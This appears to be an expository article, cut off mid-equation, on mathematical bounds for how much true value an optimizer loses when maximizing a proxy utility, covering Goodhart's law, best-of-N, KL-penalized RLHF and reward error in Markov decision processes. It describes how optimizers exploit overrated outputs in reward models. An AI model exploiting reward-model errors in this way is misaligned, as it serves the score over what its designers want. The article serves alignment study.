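# How much true value is lost when an approximate utility function is optimized: formal bounds

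## The problem and the terms needed to state it

A proxy utility function is a function that an optimizer maximizes in place of the one its designers care about. Designers use proxies because the real objective is impractical to measure or too hard to write down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the example of scientific merit, which nobody knows how to quantify, so institutions count citations instead. Similarly, companies that train language models cannot have people read every answer, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements and use it to score the answers.

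An optimizer can lose true value by maximizing a proxy that is close to the true utility function but not identical to it. Theorists have proved results for this loss that range from almost nothing to everything there was to gain, depending on details that the word "close" does not specify. The same details determine the strength of the argument that human value is fragile, meaning that pursuing a slightly wrong goal would forfeit nearly all of it.

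### Five outputs and two scores

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A language system can produce five outputs, a to e. Each has a true score, a proxy score and a probability of appearing before optimization.

| Output | Starting probability | True score V | Proxy score U | Error X = U − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
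| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | +0.52 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

The proxy is nearly right about a, b and c, which together make up 96% of what the system produces. But an optimizer that maximizes the proxy score picks e, with a true value of 0.10, over c, with a true value of 0.90, and so loses 0.80.

True utility, V, measures how good an outcome really is. Proxy utility, U, is the function the optimizer optimizes. The error, X, is the difference U − V, which is positive where the proxy overrates an outcome and negative where it underrates one. Hence U = V + X, in the notation of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). This equation holds for any U and V because X is defined as their difference. Further claims about X are assumptions, for instance that it is small or that it is statistically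 independent of V.

Regret is the best achievable true utility minus the true utility of what the optimizer chose, here 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If the optimizer ends up with a probability distribution over outcomes, the second term is the expected true utility under that distribution.

The reference policy is the distribution from which optimization starts. The table lists its probabilities in the starting column, and its expected true utility is 0.3085. Some theorems bound regret, the shortfall from the best option, while others compare the optimized policy with the reference policy. An optimizer can improve substantially on the reference policy and still have high regret. For example, raising expected true utility from 0.31 to 0.60 nearly doubles it but leaves a regret of 0.30.

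### Three models of optimization

The simplest model is exact maximization, in which the optimizer picks the available option with the highest U. An option's earlier probability doesn't affect the choice, so it doesn't matter that e used to appear only once in 200 outputs.

A second model is selection, in which the optimizer draws candidates from the reference policy and keeps those with high proxy scores. Kwa and colleagues keep every candidate that scores at least t, then let t rise. They suggest that this could describe an agent that acts at random among the actions it finds acceptable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep the top-scoring fraction α of the options and study what happens as α shrinks. The version used in practice is best-of-N, which draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-N, so stretching or squeezing the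 scale doesn't change which candidate is returned.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes how best-of-N changes the distribution of outputs. If all possible outputs are ranked by proxy score, and u is an output's position from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, then the winner's position has density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time (1 − 0.99^64 is about 0.47). A proxy error confined to that top 1% can therefore determine the result while barely changing any measure of average accuracy.

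In the five-output case, c wins with probability 0.96^N − 0.80^N, because every draw must score no higher than c and at least one must be c. With eight draws, c wins 55% of the time, and expected true utility rises from 0.31 to 0.68. More draws then lower it, to 0.35 with 64 draws and 0.29 with 100, which is below the starting point, because d and e now win almost always. As N grows, expected true utility approaches 0.10, the true utility of e.

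The third model is training with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It needs a measure of distance, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a reference policy π₀,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over outputs y. In words, take the ratio of new to old probability for each output, take its logarithm, and average over what the new policy actually produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Turning a fair coin into one that always lands heads costs log 2, or 0.69 nats. Turning the five-output system into one that always returns e costs log 200, or 5.3 nats. If the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite.

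Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of adjusting a language model to a reward model's scores, then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π₀, so a smaller β means harder optimization. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the known solution, in which the best policy makes each output's probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β). An output's weight therefore grows exponentially with its proxy score U(y). At β = 0.05, this raises e from 0.5% of outputs to 33%. Wahi finds that as β falls towards 0.05, expected true utility rises to a peak of about 0.67 and then declines to 0.40, the same pattern as with best-of-N.

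Best-of-N selection also shifts the policy, by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N−1)/N. Earlier papers treated this expression as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. For N = 64 the bound is 3.17 nats, while the actual divergence in the five-output case is 2.95. The gap can be much larger. In their example with two equally likely outputs, the actual divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as N increases.

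### Heavy and light tails

We can find the worst error among five outputs by checking each one, but when the supply of options is practically unlimited, we need to know how quickly large errors become rare. Statisticians describe this by the tail of the distribution. For example, the chance of a value above 10 is about 8 in 10²⁴ under a standard normal distribution, about 1 in 22,000 under an exponential distribution with mean 1, and 1 in 1,000 under a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³.

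The differences grow at higher thresholds. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 divides the chance of exceeding it by 8 for the power law, by 22,000 for the exponential, and by more than 10⁶⁵ for the normal distribution.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than every exponential. In Kwa and colleagues' formal definition, e^(tx) times the chance of exceeding x goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. Any other distribution is light-tailed, with the exponential itself as the boundary case. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, one of them is usually extreme and the other ordinary. Since U is the sum of V and X, the extreme part of a very high proxy score may be the error.

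Strictly speaking, a finite set of outputs cannot have a heavy tail, because its scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

### Decisions in sequence

Many results concern an agent that acts repeatedly in a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward R at each step, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return, J(π), is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. Its occupancy measure is how often it visits each state-action pair, discounted in the same way and scaled to sum to one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement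 Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition of return, but *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) multiplies the sum by 1 − γ, which makes it the average reward under the occupancy measure. At γ = 0.99 the two returns differ by a factor of 100, so a bound may look a hundred times better only because it uses the other convention.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

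The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a regularity in the data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with this wording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

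Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish two meanings of "ceases to be a good measure". In the first, which they call benign, U may stop correlating with V among options with very high proxy scores, even though V still rises to its maximum. In the second, optimization fails to maximize V. Expected V stays below its maximum however hard one optimizes in their weak case, and falls to its minimum in their strong case. Regret depends only on the level of V, so a vanishing correlation among the top scorers does not prove that value is lost.

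Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures by mechanism. In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In the extremal variant, optimization pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was built to measure. In the causal variant, the optimizer's own intervention breaks the relation, as when a teacher raises scores by altering grades, without students learning more. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals exploits the metric. A possibly legendary example is the colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras.

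The bounds mainly address the regressional and extremal variants. Theorems about independent errors and their tails formalize the regressional variant. Limits on how far a policy may move from its reference, and results on proxies that omit something valuable, apply to the extremal variant, which is harder to detect by testing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, notes that weak optimization may reveal no breakdown before strong optimization enters a very different domain. Causal and adversarial failures mostly fall outside the theory, because someone's action changes the relation between U and V after the designer has measured it. A cap on the error over all options would still cover these failures if those options included the manipulated ones, but the designer would have to know a lot in advance to establish such a cap.

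### What a guarantee has to specify

Any guarantee requires a definition of what makes a proxy close to the true utility. One proxy in Wahi's table has a largest error of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, but under the reference policy its average absolute error is only 0.054 and the correlation between U and V is 0.93. A second proxy scores a at 0.90 and c at 0.85 and gets the rest exactly right. Its largest error is also 0.90, but its average error is 0.46, and best-of-2 already lowers expected true utility from 0.31 to 0.18. Even a large error causes no loss if U exceeds V by the same constant everywhere, because the two then rank all outputs identically. Laidlaw and colleagues reject a cap on the largest error as a definition of a reasonable proxy, since in many realistic cases the proxy is wildly wrong somewhere, and they ask for correlation under a base policy instead.

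The problem statement must also specify the options over which the proxy is close to the true utility. If e is removed, exact maximization picks d, with a regret of 0.50. If d is also removed, it picks c, with a regret of zero. Giving an optimizer more options can therefore make an adequate proxy a bad one, even when the scores of the existing options stay the same.

Each model has its own parameter for the strength of optimization (N, the threshold or β), and these parameters do not convert neatly into one another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N on language models and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a similar amount of optimization. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how strongly different methods optimize. KL can still appear in a bound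 as a limit on how far the policy has moved.

The fourth matter is the tail of the error, which ordinary testing can easily miss. Suppose errors follow the power law above. If someone checks 100 outputs, the chance of seeing even one error greater than 10 is about 10%. A search through a million candidates will encounter about a thousand such errors, and it will favour the candidates that have them.

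The last question is whether the error is related to true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume independence for most of their results. Kwa and colleagues assume it for their results on light tails, but say that real errors seem to violate it. If X is independent of V, selecting for high U cannot push expected V below its starting level, because a higher V always improves an option's chance of selection. In the five-output case, best-of-100 could end up worse than no optimization because the large positive errors are on poor outputs.

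## Error that is small everywhere: the basic bound

The simplest guarantee applies when the proxy U is close to the true utility V on every available option. Let the uniform error, ε, be the largest value of |U(x) − V(x)| over all options x. An optimizer that maximizes U then loses at most 2ε of true utility.

### The proof and its extensions

Let x* be the option with the highest true utility and x̂ the option with the highest proxy score. Then:

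- V(x*) ≤ U(x*) + ε, because the proxy underrates x* by at most ε.
- U(x*) ≤ U(x̂), because no option has a higher proxy score than x̂.
- U(x̂) ≤ V(x̂) + ε, because the proxy overrates x̂ by at most ε.

Together these give V(x*) − V(x̂) ≤ 2ε, and the left-hand side is the regret.

Without further assumptions, this bound is the best possible. Suppose two options have true utilities of 1.0 and 0.8, and the proxy scores both at 0.9. The uniform error ε is 0.1, and an optimizer that picks the worse option loses 0.2, which is exactly 2ε. The loss can be nearly as large without a tie. If the worse option has a true utility of 0.801 and a proxy score of 0.901, ε is still 0.1, but the optimizer now always picks the worse option and loses 0.199.

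The bound holds for any number of options, however the errors are distributed and whether or not they are related to true value. It comes up in the debate over whether human value is fragile because it implies that a large loss requires a large error somewhere. In Wahi's five-output example, choosing e over c lost 0.80, so the proxy had to be wrong by at least 0.40 about one of those two outputs.

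Real optimizers often miss the exact maximum. If the chosen option scores within δ of the highest proxy score, the middle line of the proof becomes U(x*) ≤ U(x̂) + δ, and the regret is at most 2ε + δ. Searching harder reduces δ and so improves the guarantee. This is consistent with the five-output case, where drawing more candidates eventually made things worse, because ε is 0.90 there. That makes 2ε twice the whole range of true scores, so the bound guarantees nothing.

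The bound also holds when the options are lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and the optimizer ranks them by expected utility. If U and V differ by at most ε on every outcome, their expected utilities differ by at most ε under any lottery, so the same proof applies. A large error on one outcome has little effect if no available lottery makes that outcome likely. An error of 5 on an outcome whose probability never exceeds 1% changes expected utility by at most 0.05. When an agent acts repeatedly, errors in the reward at each step add up, so ε has to bound the error in the whole return.

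The bound also applies to training with a KL penalty. The trained policy does at least as well on the penalized objective as a policy that always returns x*, whose divergence from the reference policy is log(1/π₀(x*)). The trained policy's expected proxy score is therefore at most β · log(1/π₀(x*)) below U(x*), and this quantity replaces δ in the bound. In the five-output case, the best output has a starting probability of 0.16, so at β = 0.05 the penalty adds only 0.09 to the bound.

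Statisticians use the same argument to show that a program can learn from a sample. Here the options are candidate models, V is a model's average performance on the whole population, and U is its average performance on the sample. Uniform convergence is the condition that these two averages are within ε/2 of each other for every candidate at once. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (2025) restates the classical result that, under this condition, the candidate that does best on the sample has an average performance on the population within ε of the best candidate's.

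### Why overrating is worse than underrating

The uniform error treats overrating and underrating alike, but they affect the optimizer's choice differently. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a sharper bound. In the notation used here,

regret ≤ minₓ { [V(x*) − V(x)] + [V(x) − U(x)] } + maxₓ [U(x) − V(x)].

The expression in curly brackets adds an option's shortfall from the best to the amount by which the proxy underrates it. The bound takes the minimum of this sum over all options, so this part is small if any option is both nearly optimal and not much underrated. The final term is the largest overestimate among all options, so one badly overrated option makes it large.

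Setting x = x* in the curly brackets recovers the 2ε bound. The shortfall is then zero, and the proxy underestimates the value of x* by at most ε. The largest overestimate is also at most ε, so the sum is at most 2ε.

We can see how tight the new bound is by cancelling the two V(x) terms. That leaves V(x*) − U(x), which is smallest at the option with the highest proxy score, x̂. The exact regret is

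V(x*) − V(x̂) = [V(x*) − U(x̂)] + [U(x̂) − V(x̂)].

The bound differs from the exact regret only in using the largest overestimate of any option instead of the chosen option's overestimate. If the optimizer picks the most overrated option, the bound equals the regret. In the five-output case, the bound is 0.90 − 1.00 + 0.90 = 0.80, which is exactly the loss, while 2ε is 1.80.

Overestimating one bad option can lose more value than underestimating many good ones. Suppose that a thousand options are each worth 0.9 and one more is worth 0. If the proxy scores 999 of the good options at 0 and the other two correctly, the optimizer picks the remaining good option and loses nothing. If the proxy scores all thousand good options correctly but scores the worthless one at 1, the optimizer picks the worthless one and loses 0.9.

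Overestimates of this kind can arise from ordinary data. In an example from Buckman and colleagues, an agent chooses among 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. One good action gives 1 with probability 0.99, and the others do so with probability 0.01. The data contain 10,000 trials of the good action and one trial of each bad one. On average, ten bad actions will have a perfect record because they gave 1 on their only trial, while the good action's record is almost certainly slightly below perfect. An agent that picks the action with the best record therefore nearly always picks a bad one and loses 0.98 in expected reward, even though the average error across all actions is only about 0.02.

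Their remedy is to score each action pessimistically, using a lower estimate that allows for how little data there is. One successful trial doesn't justify much confidence, so the good action wins. If a proxy never overestimates, the largest overestimate is at most zero, and the regret is small as long as at least one good option isn't underestimated by much. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't help, because it increases the underestimates by as much as it reduces the overestimates, so the correction has to be larger where the uncertainty is greater.

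Buckman and colleagues tested this on a small gridworld and four simple video games. Agents that took the data at face value did well when the data came from random exploration, but poorly when it came from a near-optimal policy, which rarely tries bad actions. Pessimistic agents mostly avoided this problem. But in Freeway, one of the video games, the pessimistic agent barely improved on copying the behaviour in the data, while the agent that took the data at face value was nearly optimal when the data mixed good play with random moves. A worst-case bound doesn't determine which method will do better on a particular task.

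### The scale of the error

A value of ε means little without the scale of the utilities. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves its ranking of options and lotteries unchanged. If V runs from 0 to 1 and U = 100V, the uniform error is 99, but maximizing U loses nothing. Dividing both functions by 1,000 makes ε a thousand times smaller without improving the choice. Chambers and Echenique (2026) point out in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* that the distance between two utility functions is arbitrary until one fixes a normalization.

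One solution is to scale V to run from 0 to 1 and read ε as a fraction of that range. At ε = 0.5, the 2ε bound equals the whole range, so it no longer limits the loss. For instance, a proxy that scores every option at 0.5 has a uniform error of 0.5 and contains no information, so the optimizer may pick the worst option. With an error of 0.51, the proxy's scores could fall steadily from 0.51 for the worst option to 0.49 for the best, and the optimizer would then be certain to pick the worst.

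Rescaling the proxy doesn't change which option maximizes it, so we can apply the bound to whichever version of U lies closest to V. In the five-output case, replacing U with 0.41 + 0.1U cuts the uniform error from 0.90 to 0.41. The bound falls from 1.80 to 0.82, just above the actual loss of 0.80. If U and V have the same maximum over the available options, the bound even halves, because the regret then equals the overestimate of the chosen option, which is at most ε. (With a KL penalty, the scale of U does affect the result, since doubling U is equivalent to halving β.)

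*Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) also measures errors relative to the range, and allows both the payoffs and the probabilities to be approximate. Its theorem implies that when the relative errors in the two are small, they add about twice their sum to the relative loss, so errors of 3% in the payoffs and 2% in the probabilities add about 10%.

The range can be misleading, though, if it includes extreme options. Suppose one option is a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and the rest lie between 0 and 1. An error of 1% of the range is then about 10, far more than any difference among the others. It may be more useful to compare 2ε with the possible gain over the reference policy. In the five-output case that gain is 0.59, so exactly maximizing any proxy with a uniform error below 0.29 would guarantee an improvement.

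So far V has been an expected utility, but people's preferences don't quite fit expected utility theory. One of the theory's axioms, independence, requires that someone who is indifferent between two lotteries remain indifferent when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Under expected utility theory, dividing both chances of winning by four shouldn't reverse the preference. Chambers and Echenique calculate, from a standard model of such choices, that raising the 25% to 27% would be enough to remove the conflict.

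Preferences that nearly satisfy the axioms are provably close to some expected utility function. Suppose there are d + 1 possible prizes, and that adjusting the mixing proportions by less than η is always enough to restore indifference. Then some expected utility function lies within (d + 1)²η of a function that represents the actual preferences exactly, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the preferences instead nearly satisfy a related axiom, which equates a lottery over lotteries with the simple lottery that has the same overall prize probabilities, the two functions differ by less than dη.

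With three prizes and η = 0.02, these limits are 0.18 and 0.04. By the 2ε bound, someone who maximizes the expected utility function over any set of available lotteries loses at most 0.36 or 0.08, respectively. With eleven prizes, the limit from independence is 2.42, which is no restriction because two functions with values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The theorems show only that a close expected utility function exists, and a proxy that someone has written down or trained may not be that function.

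### Options nobody has examined

The proof of the 2ε bound uses the error at only two options, the truly best one and the one the optimizer picks. Designers don't know in advance which two these will be, so a guarantee has to cover every option the optimizer can reach, including those nobody has examined. If there are few options, designers can check them all. Learning theorists can often rely on a sample because each data point tests every candidate model at once, but a human judgement of one output directly shows the true utility of only that output.

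Small average error is much easier to establish than small uniform error. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a neural network on 1,000 samples of a function with one input. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large.

They also proved limits on what any learning algorithm can guarantee, even when the function to be learned is a neural network of known size. The number of samples needed for a given uniform error can grow exponentially with the number of inputs and the depth of the network. With 15 inputs, seven layers and coefficients of at most 2, guaranteeing a uniform error of 1/1024 takes more samples than there are atoms in the universe. This is true even if the algorithm chooses each sample based on earlier ones. For average squared error, the number of samples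 needs to grow only polynomially with the number of inputs.

An earlier paper by Grohs and Voigtlaender, *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021), covers the case where one knows only that neural networks can approximate the function well. The number of samples needed to reach a uniform error of ε then grows at least in proportion to ε^(−d), where d is the number of inputs. At that rate, halving the error for a function with 20 inputs takes about a million times as many samples.

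These are worst-case results, and Berner and colleagues note that extra knowledge about the function can help. For example, far fewer samples may be enough if a simple polynomial approximates it well. To get a small uniform error from a manageable number of human judgements, designers would need similar knowledge of how true utility behaves on options nobody has judged.

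## Decisions in sequence: uniform reward error in Markov decision processes

The 2ε bound also applies to an agent that acts repeatedly if we treat each policy as a single option, with its true return as V and its return under the proxy reward as U. To apply it, we must work out how far apart the two returns can be when the rewards are close at every step.

### From one step to a whole run

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the proxy reward, and let ε now be the largest difference between them for any state and action. J(π) is the true return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) is what the same policy would earn if R̂ were the reward. The policy visits the same states with the same probabilities in both cases, so only the rewards differ:

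Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · (R̂(s_t, a_t) − R(s_t, a_t)) ],

where the sum runs over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The bound on the regret follows in three steps:

- The rewards at step t differ by at most ε, and discounting multiplies this by γ^t.
- The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the two returns differ by at most ε/(1−γ).
- This holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest proxy return loses at most twice that amount, 2ε/(1−γ).

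Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same last step for any approximate model of a decision process. This step shows that the regret is at most twice the largest gap between a policy's value in the real process and its value in the model.

If the run lasts H steps without discounting, the returns differ by at most εH and the regret is at most 2εH. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, the regret is at most 2ε per step. These bounds hold even if the errors at different steps are not independent or all have the same sign.

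The finite-horizon version of the bound appears in *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026), where a learning algorithm adds random noise to its reward estimates so that nobody can recover an individual's data from its behaviour. If the noise never exceeds ζ, it adds at most 2KHζ to the regret over K episodes of H steps, or 2Hζ per episode.

An example shows that the discounted bound can't be improved. An agent must choose one of two loops and stay in it forever. The first gives a true reward of 1.00 at every step and the second gives 0.98, but the proxy reward is 0.99 in both, so the reward error is 0.01 everywhere. With γ = 0.99, the true returns are 100 and 98, while both proxy returns are 99. The agent may therefore pick the second loop and lose 2, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99). As with single choices, a slight change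 to the numbers can break the tie in favor of the second loop, with nearly the same loss.

### Relative and absolute loss

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1−γ). The regret bound contains the same factor, so it is always a fraction 2ε of that return. When γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss from choosing the worse loop grows from 2 to 20, but the largest possible return grows from 100 to 1,000, so the loss is still 2% of it. A longer horizon therefore doesn't turn a small reward error into a large relative loss, provided the agent could have earned high rewards throughout the run.

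The absolute loss matters when it is weighed against something fixed, such as a one-off effort designers might make to correct the proxy before the agent starts. In the two-loop case, the correction is worth up to 2 units at γ = 0.99 and up to 20 at γ = 0.999. A longer run therefore justifies more effort on the proxy, even though the percentage lost is the same.

A small reward error can cause a large loss even when the possible returns don't grow with the horizon. Suppose an agent can reach a goal immediately, which pays 1 and ends the run, or wait, which pays nothing. The true return then lies between 0 and 1 whatever the discount factor. If the proxy pays 0.99 for the goal and 0.01 for each step of waiting, no reward is wrong by more than ε = 0.01. But at γ = 0.99, waiting forever has a proxy return of 1.00, which is more than the 0.99 for reaching the goal. An agent that maximizes the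 proxy therefore waits forever and gets a true return of 0 instead of 1. The bound allows this loss, since 2ε/(1−γ) is 2, twice the range of true returns.

Singh and Yee (1994) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that small losses in discounted return "need not always correspond to the intuitive notion" of near success. For example, at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away has a present value of about 0.005, so an agent that never reaches it has a regret of about 0.005 but has failed at the task. A proxy can make the agent stand still if it overrates standing still by 0.0003 per step and underrates walking by the same amount. Singh and Yee advise choosing rewards and discount factors so that small numerical errors can't cause such failures.

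### Errors in estimated values

Many agents estimate the value of each state, meaning the best expected return from that state onward, rather than planning whole runs. They then act greedily, taking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state.

Singh and Yee proved that if every estimate is within κ of the true value, a greedy agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities loses at most 2γκ/(1−γ). They credit the dynamic programming theorist Dimitri Bertsekas with a slightly weaker version from 1987. The proof starts with the state from which the greedy agent loses most, where L denotes that loss.

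- The greedy action looked at least as good as the best action. The estimated values of the next states can be wrong by κ in either direction, and discounting multiplies them by γ, so the greedy action is at most 2γκ worse if the agent acts optimally afterwards.
- In fact the agent continues to act greedily. Its later losses are at most L from the next state, or γL after discounting.
- Hence L ≤ 2γκ + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γκ/(1−γ).

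This bound has almost the same form as the one for reward error, but κ is an error in a whole return, while ε is an error in a single reward. A value error can therefore cause a far larger loss than a reward error of the same size relative to its own scale.

Suppose a working machine earns 0.99 at every step. A broken one earns nothing, but the agent can repair it at any time and collect 0.99 on the same step. With γ = 0.99, both states have a true value of 99. Suppose the agent estimates 98.5 for the working machine and 99.5 for the broken one, so each estimate is off by about half a percent. Repairing has an estimated return of 0.99 + 0.99 × 98.5 = 98.505, and leaving the machine broken has the same estimated return, 0 + 0.99 × 99.5 = 98.505. The agent may therefore leave it broken, and since it faces the same tie at every later step, it may never repair it. In that case it loses all 99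 units of value, which equals Singh and Yee's upper bound.

A small reward error couldn't have produced these estimates. For the broken machine to have a value of 99.5 when the working one has 98.5, the reward for either repairing it or leaving it would have to be wrong by 0.995. If an agent plans correctly with a slightly wrong reward function, its estimates are consistent with one another, because each equals the highest available total of immediate reward and discounted future value. The estimates in the example are inconsistent, and the agent could discover this by recalculating them, since one step of lookahead lowers the broken machine's estimate from 99.5 to 98.505. Singh and Yee describe how to bound κ from such recalculations without knowing the true values. But an agent can't detect a wrong reward function this way, because its estimates may be consistent with the wrong rewards.

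### A needlessly squared horizon

One could also try to bound the effect of reward error with Singh and Yee's theorem. If the reward is wrong by at most ε, the best proxy return from any state is within ε/(1−γ) of the best true return, so κ = ε/(1−γ). Singh and Yee also extended their theorem to agents whose immediate rewards are wrong by up to ε, with the result

regret ≤ (2γκ + 2ε)/(1−γ).

Substituting κ = ε/(1−γ) gives a bound of 2ε/(1−γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 200, twice the largest possible return, whereas comparing the policies directly gave a bound of 2.

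Both calculations are correct, but the first counts the same errors many times. The value error κ already includes the reward errors at all future steps, and Singh and Yee's proof adds κ at every step because inaccurate estimates could cause a new mistake each time. Comparing the two policies directly counts each step's reward error only twice, once for the best policy and once for the chosen one.

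The loss bound can be needlessly loose in the same way when an agent estimates transition probabilities from data. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun, shows that using Singh and Yee's bound introduces "an additional horizon factor", which a more careful analysis removes. The draft also gives the direct version. If every policy's estimated value is within some tolerance of its true value, the chosen policy loses at most twice that tolerance.

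The extra factor is therefore unnecessary when the agent correctly optimizes a proxy reward over the whole run, but it is needed when the agent acts on a learned value function whose errors don't come from any nearby reward function, as with the broken machine.

### Errors about where actions lead

So far the agent has known the transition probabilities. If it plans with a model in which these are also wrong, the simulation lemma bounds the error in its predicted returns. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) for an agent that builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores. They needed to know how accurate the model had to be before the agent could rely on it.

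In their version, every reward and every individual transition probability must be within some small α of the truth. To keep the error in returns within a tolerance ε, they set α on the order of (ε/(NTG))², where N is the number of states, T is the horizon and G is the largest possible return over that horizon. Later theorists removed the number of states from the bound by measuring the error in all the next-state probabilities together.

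Let ε_R be the largest reward error. For each state and action, add up the absolute errors in the probabilities of all possible next states, and let ε_T be the largest such sum. Half of ε_T is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr give the usual modern form of the lemma:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ·ε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

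If rewards can be as high as R_max, the second term is multiplied by R_max. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses this version. For a run of H steps without discounting, Lobel and Parr's formula is ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H−1)/4. The regret is again at most twice the error in returns.

The first term is the reward bound derived above. The second grows with the square of the horizon because a transition error can happen at any step and can put the agent in a state where every later reward is different, whereas a reward error changes only the reward at one step.

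Lobel and Parr also showed that the second term exaggerates the effect of larger errors. If a model misplaces 1% of the probability at every step, the usual proof adds up these errors until they exceed 100%, although an agent can't be in the wrong place more than all of the time. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the true and predicted distributions over states still overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least 0.99^t remains. This led them to the bound

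|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1−ε_T/2)).

They used a pair of two-state processes to prove that the bound is the best possible. In one, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with reward 0. With a 1% chance of moving and γ = 0.99, the return falls from 100 to about 50. The table shows the largest possible error in a policy's return as a share of the maximum return.

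| Discount factor γ | Reward error of 0.01 | 1% of probability misplaced, usual bound | 1% of probability misplaced, exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 999% | 91% |

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward error "is not severe compared to the model error". This is right when the two errors are similarly small and the horizon is long. But if designers know well how an environment behaves and know the true reward only roughly, the reward term may still be larger.

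### Large errors in a few states

A maximum error gives no information about how common the error is, or about how long the agent can stay where it occurs.

Suppose an environment has 1,000 states and the proxy reward is exactly right in 999 of them. In the remaining state, the true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is 1. The average error across states is only 0.001, but the maximum error ε is 1, so at γ = 0.99 the bound is 200, which is too large to guarantee anything. Suppose also that the best policy receives a true reward of 0.9 at every step, for a return of 90. If the agent can enter the faulty state immediately and stay there, doing so gives a proxy return of 100 and a true return of 0. Optimizing the proxy therefore loses 90 in true return.

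Now suppose the agent can visit the faulty state only once per run. The proxy then overstates any policy's return by at most 1 and never understates it, so the agent loses at most 1 in true return. The maximum error and the average error across states are the same as before.

The difference lies in the policy's occupancy measure d_π, its discounted share of visits to each state and action:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · Σ d_π(s, a) · (R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)),

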